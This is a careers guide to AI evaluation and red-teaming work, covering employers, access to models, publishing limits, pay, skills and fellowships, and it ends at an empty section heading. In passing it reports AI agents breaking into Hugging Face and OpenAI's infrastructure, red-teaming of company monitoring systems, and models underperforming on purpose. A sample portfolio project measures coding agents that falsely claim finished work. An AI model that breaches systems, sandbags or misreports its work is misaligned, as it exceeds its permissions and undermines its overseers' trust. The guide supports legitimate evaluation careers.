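Governments began hiring evaluators in 2023. Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out Britain's plans for a testing body. The United States founded its own institute the same year. The British institute called itself the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety, so most of its jobs were new. Its early adverts were for people to lead tests of cyber misuse, loss of control and safeguards.

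Company safety frameworks created a different sort of demand, because a company that ties its release decisions to test results needs somebody to run the tests for each new model. METR, which helped to propose such frameworks, reports that most major AI developers have adopted them. METR also says in its recruiter advert that several leading companies were building their own evaluation teams, inspired by its work. METR has an interest in claiming the credit, but the companies' adverts confirm that the teams exist. Late in 2025, Apollo wanted an engineer to run evaluation campaigns on major companies' models every couple of weeks, a schedule that would be hard for researchers to keep up as a side project.

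Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Companies can't drop this binding duty as easily as a voluntary promise, but they can meet it with existing staff, so it doesn't guarantee new jobs. The law also gives the European AI Office, which supervises these developers, a reason to buy expertise. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

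The American commitments are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest cyber abilities. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that set out four commitments without dates.

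Deadlines followed in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also due to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

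The number of jobs this will create is hard to predict. A company that already has a safety team may only need to give that team a new task, and several companies could hire the same auditor. METR is an awkward candidate for a paid audit because it says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it does make heavy use of free access to their models. Commercial evaluators don't have this problem. If the companies choose large accounting or consulting firms, many of the new jobs could be at employers with little history in this field.

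### Promises, adverts and hires

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury promised UK AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This is nearly twice UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million. The announcement included no number of new posts, and any hiring could come long after it.

The AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings that month. Four were expressions of interest, which let an employer collect names without a vacancy. Two of the others were for team or project leaders and one was for a senior engineer, roles that do not suit beginners. The last was for the institute's red team.

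The AI Security Institute also says on its home page that it is growing quickly. Four firm vacancies do not disprove that, because the institute may have been between hiring rounds, the new money may not have arrived, and one advert for research engineers or scientists can fill several posts. But the Treasury's announcement alone would lead a reader to expect more openings than a candidate could find.

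METR shows a similar gap on a smaller scale. In April 2025, when it had about 25 staff, it listed ten openings and a general expression of interest. Four of the openings were in operations, one was for a contractor, and the other five were regular jobs in research and engineering. By September, the outside count put METR's staff at 31. If both figures are right, METR grew by about six people, though it may also have hired replacements for people who left.

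Adverts can also stay up for months. Jobera lists one METR research advert as posted on 10 March 2026 and last seen on 12 June. A monthly count of METR's vacancies would have included that advert about four times. The post may have been hard to fill, or METR may have wanted to hire several people for it.

American plans for CAISI have gone through several versions without producing a comparable rise in funding. One bill would make the centre permanent in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it would need. A House committee had approved the bill unanimously by July 2026, but committee approval does not itself fund any jobs. The centre has meanwhile invited experts to come forward, though NIST's *Express Interest in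 Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements as well as federal hiring, so some who respond may never become employees.

Claims from people who sell evaluations or advertise jobs deserve similar caution. Apollo Research (2026) reported "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations when it announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo knows the demand for its own work, but it also had a new company to promote. It was also setting up a separate team to build products that monitor agents, so not all of its growth will be in evaluation. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gave more specific plans, announcing an office in Washington and further hiring rounds for research, policy and national security staff before the end of the year.

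The founder of one AI safety job board has described evaluation and red-team hiring as explosive, in a post based on recent adverts that gave no counts. Hiring may well be growing, but the founder has a strong incentive to report a boom in the jobs the board lists.

### Where growth has stalled or could stall

CAISI was having difficulties even before the debate over its budget. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and changed its mandate to focus more on national security and foreign AI. Its basic funding stayed flat. A new director who started in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

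By November the centre still had no permanent leader. Other staff had also left, and the budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. Some critics feared political interference with its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring in more money.

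The centre had also stopped publishing its test results. In June, a US senator asked the administration about reports that it had ordered the stop (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre's duties have not been reduced. Under its latest name and remit, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include testing American and foreign systems, looking for hidden backdoors and helping industry to write standards. On IFP's assumptions, the basic $10 million would pay for about 22 people to do all this. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

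Nonprofit evaluators depend on a small number of donors. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, helped start Apollo Research, one of the best-known evaluators, with a grant described in *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. It also funds research more widely. In the project that classified conference papers, 120 safety papers listed Open Philanthropy as a funder, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. If one foundation changed its priorities, several employers might have to stop hiring at once.

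METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, which narrows its choice of donors further. These restrictions help protect its independence, but they exclude many of the people who know the work best and can afford to support it. Apollo can now raise money from investors and earn it from customers. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that sells mainly to them could lose much of its income if one of them started doing its own testing.

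## Choosing between AI companies, government institutes and outside evaluators

AI companies have the models and decide whether to release them, but they control what their staff publish. Government institutes have no product to sell, although they usually pay less and their priorities can change when new politicians take charge. Outside evaluators can criticise a company in public, but they see only what the company agrees to show them.

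### Access to unreleased models

Company evaluators are closest to new models because their colleagues build them, but few will see a competitor's unreleased model. The AI Security Institute's red team can test several companies' models before release, so it may be a better choice for someone who wants to compare models.

Outside evaluators negotiate access with each company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that by default the company provides models it intends to release. For GPT-5, it also gave outside groups early versions of the model and some of the company's own test results. Groups studying cyber and biological risks tested the model with and without safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This text can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming when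 its final answers might not.

Some outside evaluation involves no direct testing. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders could afford to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations in a review whose scope it describes as intentionally narrow. Someone who hopes to attack models at an outside evaluator might instead spend several weeks reading another team's results.

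Not everyone at an evaluator sees every model it has. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see its answers. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warns them not to forecast on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. It also warns them not to confirm that METR has no access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have.

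### How METR came to work inside companies

METR began in 2022 with informal evaluations for Anthropic and OpenAI. It later used internal information about how a company had trained its model, reviewed a company's risk analysis, and did red-teaming from inside a company, according to its own list of its firsts. Tests of a finished model reveal little about how a company uses its models internally or whether its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. METR reported a three-week placement at Anthropic in March 2026, and has since published work on red-teaming Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems.

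The best account of the terms outside evaluators work under comes from an investigation of the incident last summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt came on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat.

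The researchers' access improved as they asked for more. They started with about 285 transcripts, and after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, and the researchers had to paraphrase others. The first page includes a statement that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not tell how much the cuts mattered.

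Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, anyone who needs an invitation for the next investigation will feel some of the same pressure, whereas an official accident investigator can often demand the evidence.

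METR is now recruiting for more of these placements. According to its advert, cyberforensics staff can expect to spend up to several weeks at a time inside a company, probably with one to four colleagues.

### Influence over releases

The company decides whether to release its model, no matter who tested it, but its own evaluators can take their findings straight to the people responsible. OpenAI expects its cyber specialist to give recommendations to the security, research, product and policy teams, but the job advert doesn't mention any power to stop a release.

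Outsiders can also influence deployment decisions. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal oversight body. OpenAI reports that it changed its final experiments on outside reviewers' advice and explained why it rejected some suggestions. The AI Security Institute also says its findings inform companies' deployment decisions, which is less than the power to veto them.

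An insider's influence can disappear in a reorganisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team in 2026. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness. The work may continue elsewhere in the company, but someone who joined for direct access to decision-makers could lose it.

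### Freedom to publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. One excerpt lets evaluators use their results in non-commercial research if they leave out OpenAI's confidential information and get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and anything the evaluator produces with a model that is still unreleased on the planned publication date. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit the grounds on which it can refuse approval.

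The terms in a second excerpt are less restrictive. Most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets, and evaluators may publish non-commercial research based on the public version of a model. An evaluator who found a problem in an early version might therefore have to reproduce it in the public version before writing about it freely.

These terms do not prevent all criticism. In a published review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR also restricts what its staff say about AI companies. They may compare the measured performance of two companies' models, but outside official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. A researcher who wants to comment freely on AI news may find these limits hard.

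Company employees can face tighter limits on what they publish. Miles Brundage, who led policy work on advanced AI at OpenAI, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a later WIRED report that at least two employees had quit over the company's reluctance to publish negative findings from its economic research. One of them, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, now works at METR. These cases concern policy and economics work at one company, so they don't show how it treats evaluation papers.

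Government institutes differ in how open they are. The AI Security Institute offers staff opportunities to publish, and its detailed account of its own July incident is good evidence that it will release embarrassing material. CAISI stopped publishing its test results.

### Money and independence

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says the payment never depends on the result. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a paid evaluator may still want the next contract.

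METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. It would have struggled to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts without the credits. METR also lists the AI Security Institute among its donors on its *About* page, so the two organisations are not entirely separate checks on the companies.

Company employees who hold equity gain when their employer's products succeed, so a delayed launch could cost them money. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't make their findings wrong. In a guide based on the situation in 2023, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours also reported that some experts worry about people at AI companies adopting their colleagues' views without hearing a good argument for them. The same could happen at an institute or a nonprofit, where everyone may share the opposite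 assumptions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said publicly that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, but gave no details. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

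Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

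In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they had followed the working norms of the time, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. They argue that if behaviour that was normal a month ago can now get someone fired, everyone at OpenAI has to guess where the line is. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement. NPR reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the researchers also fear OpenAI will retreat from a recent safety commitment, and that the company denies this.

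The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the same sensitive information. The researchers may be right that their colleagues routinely worked in the same way. But the dispute shows that permission to work with an outside evaluator may not cover every document, message or opinion an employee might share. Anyone taking such a role should ask for written rules on what they can share, through which channel and with whose approval.

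Outside evaluators can also depend on employees' willingness to talk. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI staff to explain how the company had put together its data. If employees become afraid to talk, an evaluator may learn much less, even with the same formal access.

### What the adverts pay

METR's recent salary ranges are higher than OpenAI's, which may surprise anyone who expects a nonprofit to pay badly.

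| Employer and role | Advertised annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, red team specialist (cyber) | $198,000 to $320,000, plus equity | August 2026 |
| METR, research engineer | $180,000 to $420,000 | About early 2024 |
| METR, evaluation execution | $286,000 to $503,000 | August 2026 |
| METR, cyberforensics | $402,048 to $578,583 | August 2026 |
| UK AISI, red team | £65,000 to £145,000 | 2026 |

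The ranges cover different jobs, so they do not show what one person would earn at each employer. The METR figures from 2024 and 2026 also do not show how much its staff's pay has risen. Someone in the middle of OpenAI's range would need equity worth about $135,000 a year to match the middle of METR's range for evaluation execution. OpenAI's shares could be worth far more or less than that, and employees may not be able to sell them when they want to. METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer, but it matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary and describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies.

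The British salaries are much lower, but the pension is unusually generous. The institute splits each salary into a base and a technical allowance, and pays 28.97% of the base alone into the pension. At level 5, the base is £61,620 and the allowance is £43,380 to £53,380, for a total salary of £105,000 to £115,000. The pension contribution at that level is about £17,850.

Promotion doesn't always increase the pension contribution. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary of £74,605, so the contribution is about £21,600 at both, and their total salaries differ only in the allowance. Secondees, who join the institute on loan from another employer, may get different benefits.

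OpenAI's job is in San Francisco or Seattle and METR's are in Berkeley, all expensive places to live. London is also expensive, but the institute lets some staff work from government offices in cities such as Birmingham or Cardiff. At an exchange rate of about $1.37 to the pound, its highest salary would equal the bottom of OpenAI's range. Rent, tax, healthcare and pensions could narrow or widen the pay gap, depending on the person.

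### Before accepting

The signs of a bad choice differ by type of employer. At a company, managers might thank an evaluator for a serious finding but still release the model on the original date, or internal reviewers might cut a paper's main result. At a government institute, staff might wait months for a company to grant access, or a change of leadership might end their project. At an outside evaluator, access might run out just as results become interesting, or a report might become milder with each draft. Any of these can happen once for a good reason, but if they keep happening, the employer probably can't offer what the evaluator joined for.

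Savings make it easier to leave a job, and 80,000 Hours suggests building up enough to live on for at least six to twelve months. It also warns people against taking jobs at leading AI companies if they would be unable to leave when it seemed right. Former members of the team may answer some of the following questions more frankly than a hiring manager would.

- Which of the team's findings changed or delayed a release in the past year?
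- Which unreleased models does this team see, how long before launch, and can it test them without safeguards?
- Who has to approve a publication, on what grounds can they refuse, and when did they last do so?
- What may staff share with outside evaluators, government institutes and other companies, and where has the employer written this down?
- What happens to an employee who disagrees with a risk assessment, and who outside their own management will hear the objection?
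- How much of the pay is base salary, allowance or equity, and which parts count towards the pension?
- Who pays for the team's work and its use of models, and for how long is that money secure?
- If the employer broke up the team, what job would its members have?
- What may former employees say about the work after they leave?

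## The skills employers want and how they test for them

Employers want evaluators who can build a test, get the best performance from a model and explain what the result means. Few insist on a particular degree. Apollo Research welcomes self-taught candidates. According to UK AISI's September 2026 *Control Red Team* advert, applicants don't need a computer science degree or a first-author conference paper, though either would be welcome evidence.

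### What each skill is for

Software engineering was the skill METR most wanted in mid-2026. METR was hiring mainly for the team that runs its evaluations, where engineering and fast execution matter much more than research science. Its cloud infrastructure post requires at least eight years of professional experience. The minimum for researchers is lower, and in its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advert METR asks for someone who can quickly write a Python script to answer an important question from data. The best proof of engineering skill is code that other people use. UK AISI wants clean, documented, reusable code, so a small repository that a stranger can install and run is better evidence than a list of programming languages on a CV.

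Elicitation matters whenever a low score could mean that the evaluator used the model badly. Apollo calls this skill "LLM steering" and counts prompting, building agents, and further training on examples or with rewards as part of it. A candidate can demonstrate it by improving a model's score on a fixed set of tasks, then checking that the improvement carries over to held-out tasks, in case the candidate only tuned the prompts to the answers in the first set.

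Experimental design helps an evaluator decide what a result means. If an agent deletes a log file, it might be hiding something or tidying up, and the evaluator needs a test that would come out differently in the two cases. Apollo asks for people who look for such alternative explanations and test them. Task writers also have to notice when instructions can be read in two ways, which is why METR, in its *Task Development Engineer* advert, asks for close attention to ambiguity. Good evidence of skill in experimental design would be an experiment that showed the candidate's first interpretation was wrong.

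The work requires statistics more often than job adverts mention it. OpenAI does ask its cyber red-teamer for "statistically grounded analysis", but *A starter guide for model evaluations* covers data analysis and plotting without discussing how to tell a real difference from chance. A candidate can stand out by reporting the number of tries, giving a range for the result, and treating repeated runs of one task as related.

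The ability to read transcripts carefully is harder to prove. METR requires the people who run its evaluations to spot bugs in transcripts. A candidate could demonstrate this skill by publishing fifty labelled transcripts with the reasons for each label and reporting how often a second reader agreed.

Writing samples are easier to provide. UK AISI will consider a paper, a blog post, an internal report or even a very good social media thread, as long as it shows the reasoning as well as the result. OpenAI wants people who can explain a finding's limitations to colleagues from different backgrounds.

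Deep knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity or biology matters when judging whether a model's answer would work in practice. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* advert (2026) asks for deep security expertise and offers $320,000 to $850,000 a year, while OpenAI's range for its cyber red-teamer ends at $320,000. The Anthropic advert also asks for strong Python and research experience with agents, so security knowledge alone would probably not be enough. Anthropic accepts security tools, demonstrations and contest results as evidence. For a biologist, the equivalent would be laboratory experience and a record of judging whether other people's protocols work.

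### Four profiles

Most jobs combine these skills in different proportions.

| Profile | Needs to be very good at | Also needs | Persuasive proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Reliable software, agent harnesses, large numbers of runs | Enough experimental design to see when a bug has changed a result | Code that others use, or long experience for senior infrastructure posts |
| Scientist | Choosing what to measure, ruling out other explanations, writing | Enough engineering to run the experiments | A report that tests a rival explanation |
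| Red-teamer | Finding the route a capable attacker would take | Code to automate attacks, and clear reports | Flaws reported responsibly, attack tools |
| Subject expert | Judging whether an answer works and adds to the danger | Enough knowledge of models to notice a poor harness | A professional record, or a set of tasks with expert grading |

People skilled in more than one area, such as security and evaluation engineering, can be especially useful. A security specialist who has never run an evaluation may conclude that a model is weak when the test harness is actually faulty. An engineer without security knowledge may report harmless code as dangerous.

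### What has dated in Apollo's guide

Apollo shared its guide in November 2023 and was still recommending it to applicants in October 2025. Its advice on looking for other explanations and learning through projects is still useful, but its advice on tools is out of date. The guide suggests LangChain and OpenAI's evals framework, and describes both as early-stage packages. By October 2025, Apollo had switched to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that UK AISI builds. The guide's links to prompting tutorials are also less useful now, and a newcomer would learn more by building an agent and watching it fail.

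In 2023, Apollo Research suggested that people learning to program could ask language models for feedback on their code. Its *We're hiring* page now lists fluent daily use of AI tools and coding agents among its criteria.

The guide also recommends being a generalist who gets things done quickly, though Apollo expected evaluators to specialise as the field matured. Many employers now want specialists. OpenAI asks for depth in either security or evaluation, and METR has separate jobs for writing tasks, running evaluations and maintaining the cloud systems. Newcomers can still contribute very early to small projects, as Apollo claimed, but that doesn't mean employers will hire them.

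### A portfolio project from start to finish

Apollo chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, who led the writing of the guide, strongly recommends starting with a hands-on project. For example, a candidate could measure how often a coding agent reports a job as finished when it isn't. This is a good subject because the answer matters to anyone who uses agents, the tests are inexpensive, and the results won't help anyone do harm.

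The candidate starts with a rough measurement, giving one agent ten small programming tasks, some of them impossible because a necessary file is missing, and reading its final messages. An afternoon of this should show whether the problem occurs and what it looks like. The agent might write that everything works, or produce a cheerful summary that omits the failure. The candidate has to decide whether such a summary counts as a false claim.

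The formal test might have 40 impossible tasks and 20 possible ones. The possible tasks would catch an agent that reports failure every time. A hidden check shows whether the work is done, and a written rule defines what counts as a claim of success. The candidate runs each task five times and uses another model to grade the final messages. They also grade a hundred messages by hand, without seeing the model's grades, and then compare the two sets of grades.

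Suppose the agent makes 60 false claims in its 200 runs on the impossible tasks, a rate of 30%. The candidate now has to challenge this result, perhaps by asking whether the agent knew it had failed. The transcripts show that it saw an error in 120 runs and falsely claimed success in 12 of them (10%). In the other 80 runs, it never checked its work and falsely claimed success in 48 (60%). The overall rate doesn't distinguish between these two problems, which a developer would probably fix in different ways.

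Other attacks could change the results again. An instruction such as "make sure everything works" might push the agent towards claiming success, so the candidate should try other wordings. The candidate should also base the error bars on 40 tasks rather than 200 independent runs. If the grading model's scores differ from the hand grades on vague messages, the candidate may need to write a clearer grading rule and test it on a new set of hand-graded messages.

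The candidate then publishes the code, model version, prompts, harness, budget and grading rule, but withholds a few tasks so that later models can't learn all the answers from the internet. Near the main result, the candidate should state that the tasks are short and artificial, that they tested one agent in one harness, and that the same agent might behave differently on a job that takes all day.

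A strong write-up of this project would report the 10% and 60% lying rates, explain why the candidate stopped trusting the initial 30% figure, and include randomly chosen transcripts rather than just the three most shocking. It would also describe what didn't work, such as a grading rule the candidate had to abandon. An employer can learn more from these failures than from a polished chart, because evaluators spend much of their time finding faults in their own tests.

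### Tools and training programmes

Inspect is the most useful tool to learn first. UK AISI describes it in its *Software Engineer* advert as part of the shared infrastructure for its research, and METR runs it through its own cloud software, Hawk. Beginners can start with existing evaluations. In its *Evaluations Engineer* advert, which closed in January 2026, Apollo suggested preparing for interviews by running evaluations from the Inspect Evals collection and comparing models. METR has contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1, which a candidate could use to check a write-up for missing information.

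Training programmes offer supervision, which is harder to get on your own. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches the engineering skills that many research fellowships expect. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, pairs people with experienced researchers for a 12-week project. Most of the dates below come from Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), updated on 4 November. The MATS website lists the dates and funding for its next summer programme.

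| Programme | Format | Next dates, as of early December 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, full-time | Applications open 17 December; runs 1 June to 20 August 2027 | $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, housing and meals |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, London | June to September 2027; expressions of interest open | £15,000 |
| ERA | 10 weeks, Cambridge | 18 January to 26 March 2027; applications closed | Stipend and expenses |
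| Astra | Five months, Berkeley | Expressions of interest open | $8,400 a month |
| ARENA | Four to five weeks, London | Expressions of interest open | Costs covered; course materials free online |

The full-time fellowships select a small share of their applicants. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants, or roughly 5%. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, reports that Anthropic's fellowship took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, or under 1.6%. SPAR, an unpaid, part-time online programme that people can do while keeping their jobs, was easier to enter. About 20% of people who applied to three to five of its projects that autumn got in.

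MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, but this doesn't show how many would have done so without the programme. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. It also cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026. With so few vacancies at the main evaluators, a fellowship on a CV won't be rare enough to win a job. The candidate's work during the fellowship and the supervisor's opinion of it should matter more.

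### From application to offer

**Application.** Most employers start with a CV and some questions. Apollo uses AI tools to help screen applicants, but a person reads every CV. Anthropic asks why applicants want to work there, and suggests that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long. UK AISI lets applicants use AI for help, but may withdraw an application that presents AI-generated ideas or someone else's experience as the applicant's own.

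METR's process may include a code screen, usually a short test that removes applicants who can't program well enough. Evidence from MATS suggests that employers shouldn't rely too heavily on such tests. It comes from an unsigned working analysis of MATS (2026) admissions data, hosted outside the organisation's own website. The page *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores on a standard coding test with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings in three rounds of applications.

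Coding test scores were a reasonable guide to who got into the fellowship, but not to how well they did afterwards. A randomly chosen successful applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 70% to 78% of the time. But among the fellows whose mentors later rated them, the correlation between coding scores and ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three rounds, each with 57 to 71 people.

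Coding ability may still matter despite this result. Mentors rated only people who had already got in, and someone with a weak coding score probably needed another strength to do so. This selection can hide a real relationship between coding scores and mentors' ratings. The test could still be useful for ruling out people who can't program at all, even if small differences between good programmers are of little use to an employer.

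MATS was using a different sort of test by its autumn 2026 round. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant describes first having to write good evaluations of a language model's output, then taking a research test that involved proposing hypotheses and deciding which to follow up. The applicant got a place despite scoring 435 out of 600 on the first test, apparently one of the lower scores.

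**Take-home test.** Apollo's take-home task lasts two to two and a half hours and closely resembles the job. METR pays for its work tests, subject to visa and other restrictions. Candidates can practise by building a small agent evaluation within a similar time limit. They should leave some of that time to check the result and explain it, since a grader can't otherwise tell a sound result from a lucky one.

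Apollo typically holds three one-hour, role-specific interviews based on real work rather than general coding puzzles, then a further hour with its leadership about motivation and fit. UK AISI may hold separate behavioural and research interviews before a final conversation with senior leaders. One MATS applicant had a 25-minute interview for a place with OpenAI's safety team and had to present a paper received the day before. Reading the interviewer's earlier papers didn't help, but the applicant's own research proposal did come up again.

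METR typically ends its hiring process with a paid work trial of about two days at its office, and covers travel and lodging. In a general notice from 2023, it described one to four weeks as ideal. The shorter trial will suit people who can't leave another job for a month, but gives colleagues little time to see how a candidate handles an experiment that goes wrong.

**Security vetting.** Successful candidates at UK AISI must pass a criminal record check and get baseline personnel security standard (BPSS) clearance before they start. The institute also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some jobs require higher clearance. It may be able to hire people of any nationality. Before giving notice at a current job, candidates may want to ask how long the checks will take.

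At Apollo, the calls, test and interviews take six and a half or seven hours in total, not counting the application or preparation. The company aims for new staff to start within three months of applying. It doesn't give feedback on CVs or screening calls, but people can apply again after six months, or sooner if their experience has changed significantly. METR warns applicants that people have falsely claimed to recruit for it, and says it never asks candidates to pay for tests, equipment or training.

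### Why references count so much

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. They described a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. A researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations may have money to hire more staff but be unable to train them. They then look for people who can work with little help.

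A bad hire at such an organisation uses up supervision that someone else needed. Employers therefore rely most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trust. Ordinary academic references help much less because, as one interviewee complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A researcher who has supervised twenty fellows can compare a candidate with the other nineteen.

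The interviewees also wanted more people with research taste, meaning good judgement about which questions are worth pursuing and how large a project should be. Some found three-month fellowships too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used only for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. These wishes conflict, but MATS includes both among its recommendations. The interviewees said that leading AI companies often give jobs putting safety measures into products to existing engineers, but can still consider outsiders with expertise in areas such as evaluation for research.

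MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and one person conducted the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many people held each view. What employers say they value may also differ from how they choose candidates. The interviews covered AI safety in general, so they can't show whether evaluation teams are more or less selective than others. MATS also has an interest in finding that mentors' references matter, because it runs a fellowship that supplies them.

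In the admissions analysis, references from people at AI safety organisations were the type most strongly linked to selection. They were only modestly linked to mentors' later ratings, and other parts of the application explained most of the link with ratings. So a well-known referee may help a candidate get in more than they help an employer choose well. All the application information together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round, so selectors should expect to reject some people who would have done well.

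### Applying without contacts

The most direct solution is to work with someone whose opinion employers trust. SPAR is a reasonable place to start because it accepts more people and fits around a job. Another route begins with a three-day online hackathon run by Apart Research. According to the roadmap, 5% to 20% of submissions lead to a four-to-six-week programme called Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants continue to a fellowship lasting several months. Only about 2% to 8% of submissions lead to a fellowship, but the hackathon takes just a weekend, and the project can go into a portfolio either way.

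Open-source work can also introduce a candidate to possible referees. Maintainers can see how someone works when that person finds and fixes a broken task in Inspect Evals and responds well to criticism. UK AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert includes strong open-source projects among the evidence it values. A candidate could also reproduce a published evaluation, test one explanation the researchers didn't consider, and send them the result with a specific question. According to Apollo's guide, researchers often respond to a good proposal from a newcomer. A short message with a finding is more likely to get an answer than a request for general career advice.

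People without contacts should still apply, but one person's success is limited evidence of their chances. The applicant who joined OpenAI's MATS group had no machine learning on their CV, but they had an internship at a well-known technology company and three research papers in other subjects, one co-written with a prominent mathematician. Eight of the nine groups they applied to rejected them, as had two other fellowships. The process took 35 to 40 hours, more than half of it on essays. They now recommend applying to three to five groups and writing more carefully for each.

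Experienced security engineers and machine-learning researchers may not need a fellowship. The roadmap advises people with both engineering skill and several publications to apply only to the most selective programmes or go straight to full-time jobs. It estimates that most others need a year or more to move into the field, so it makes sense for them to start with part-time projects before giving up a salary.

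## Getting in through competitions and bug bounties

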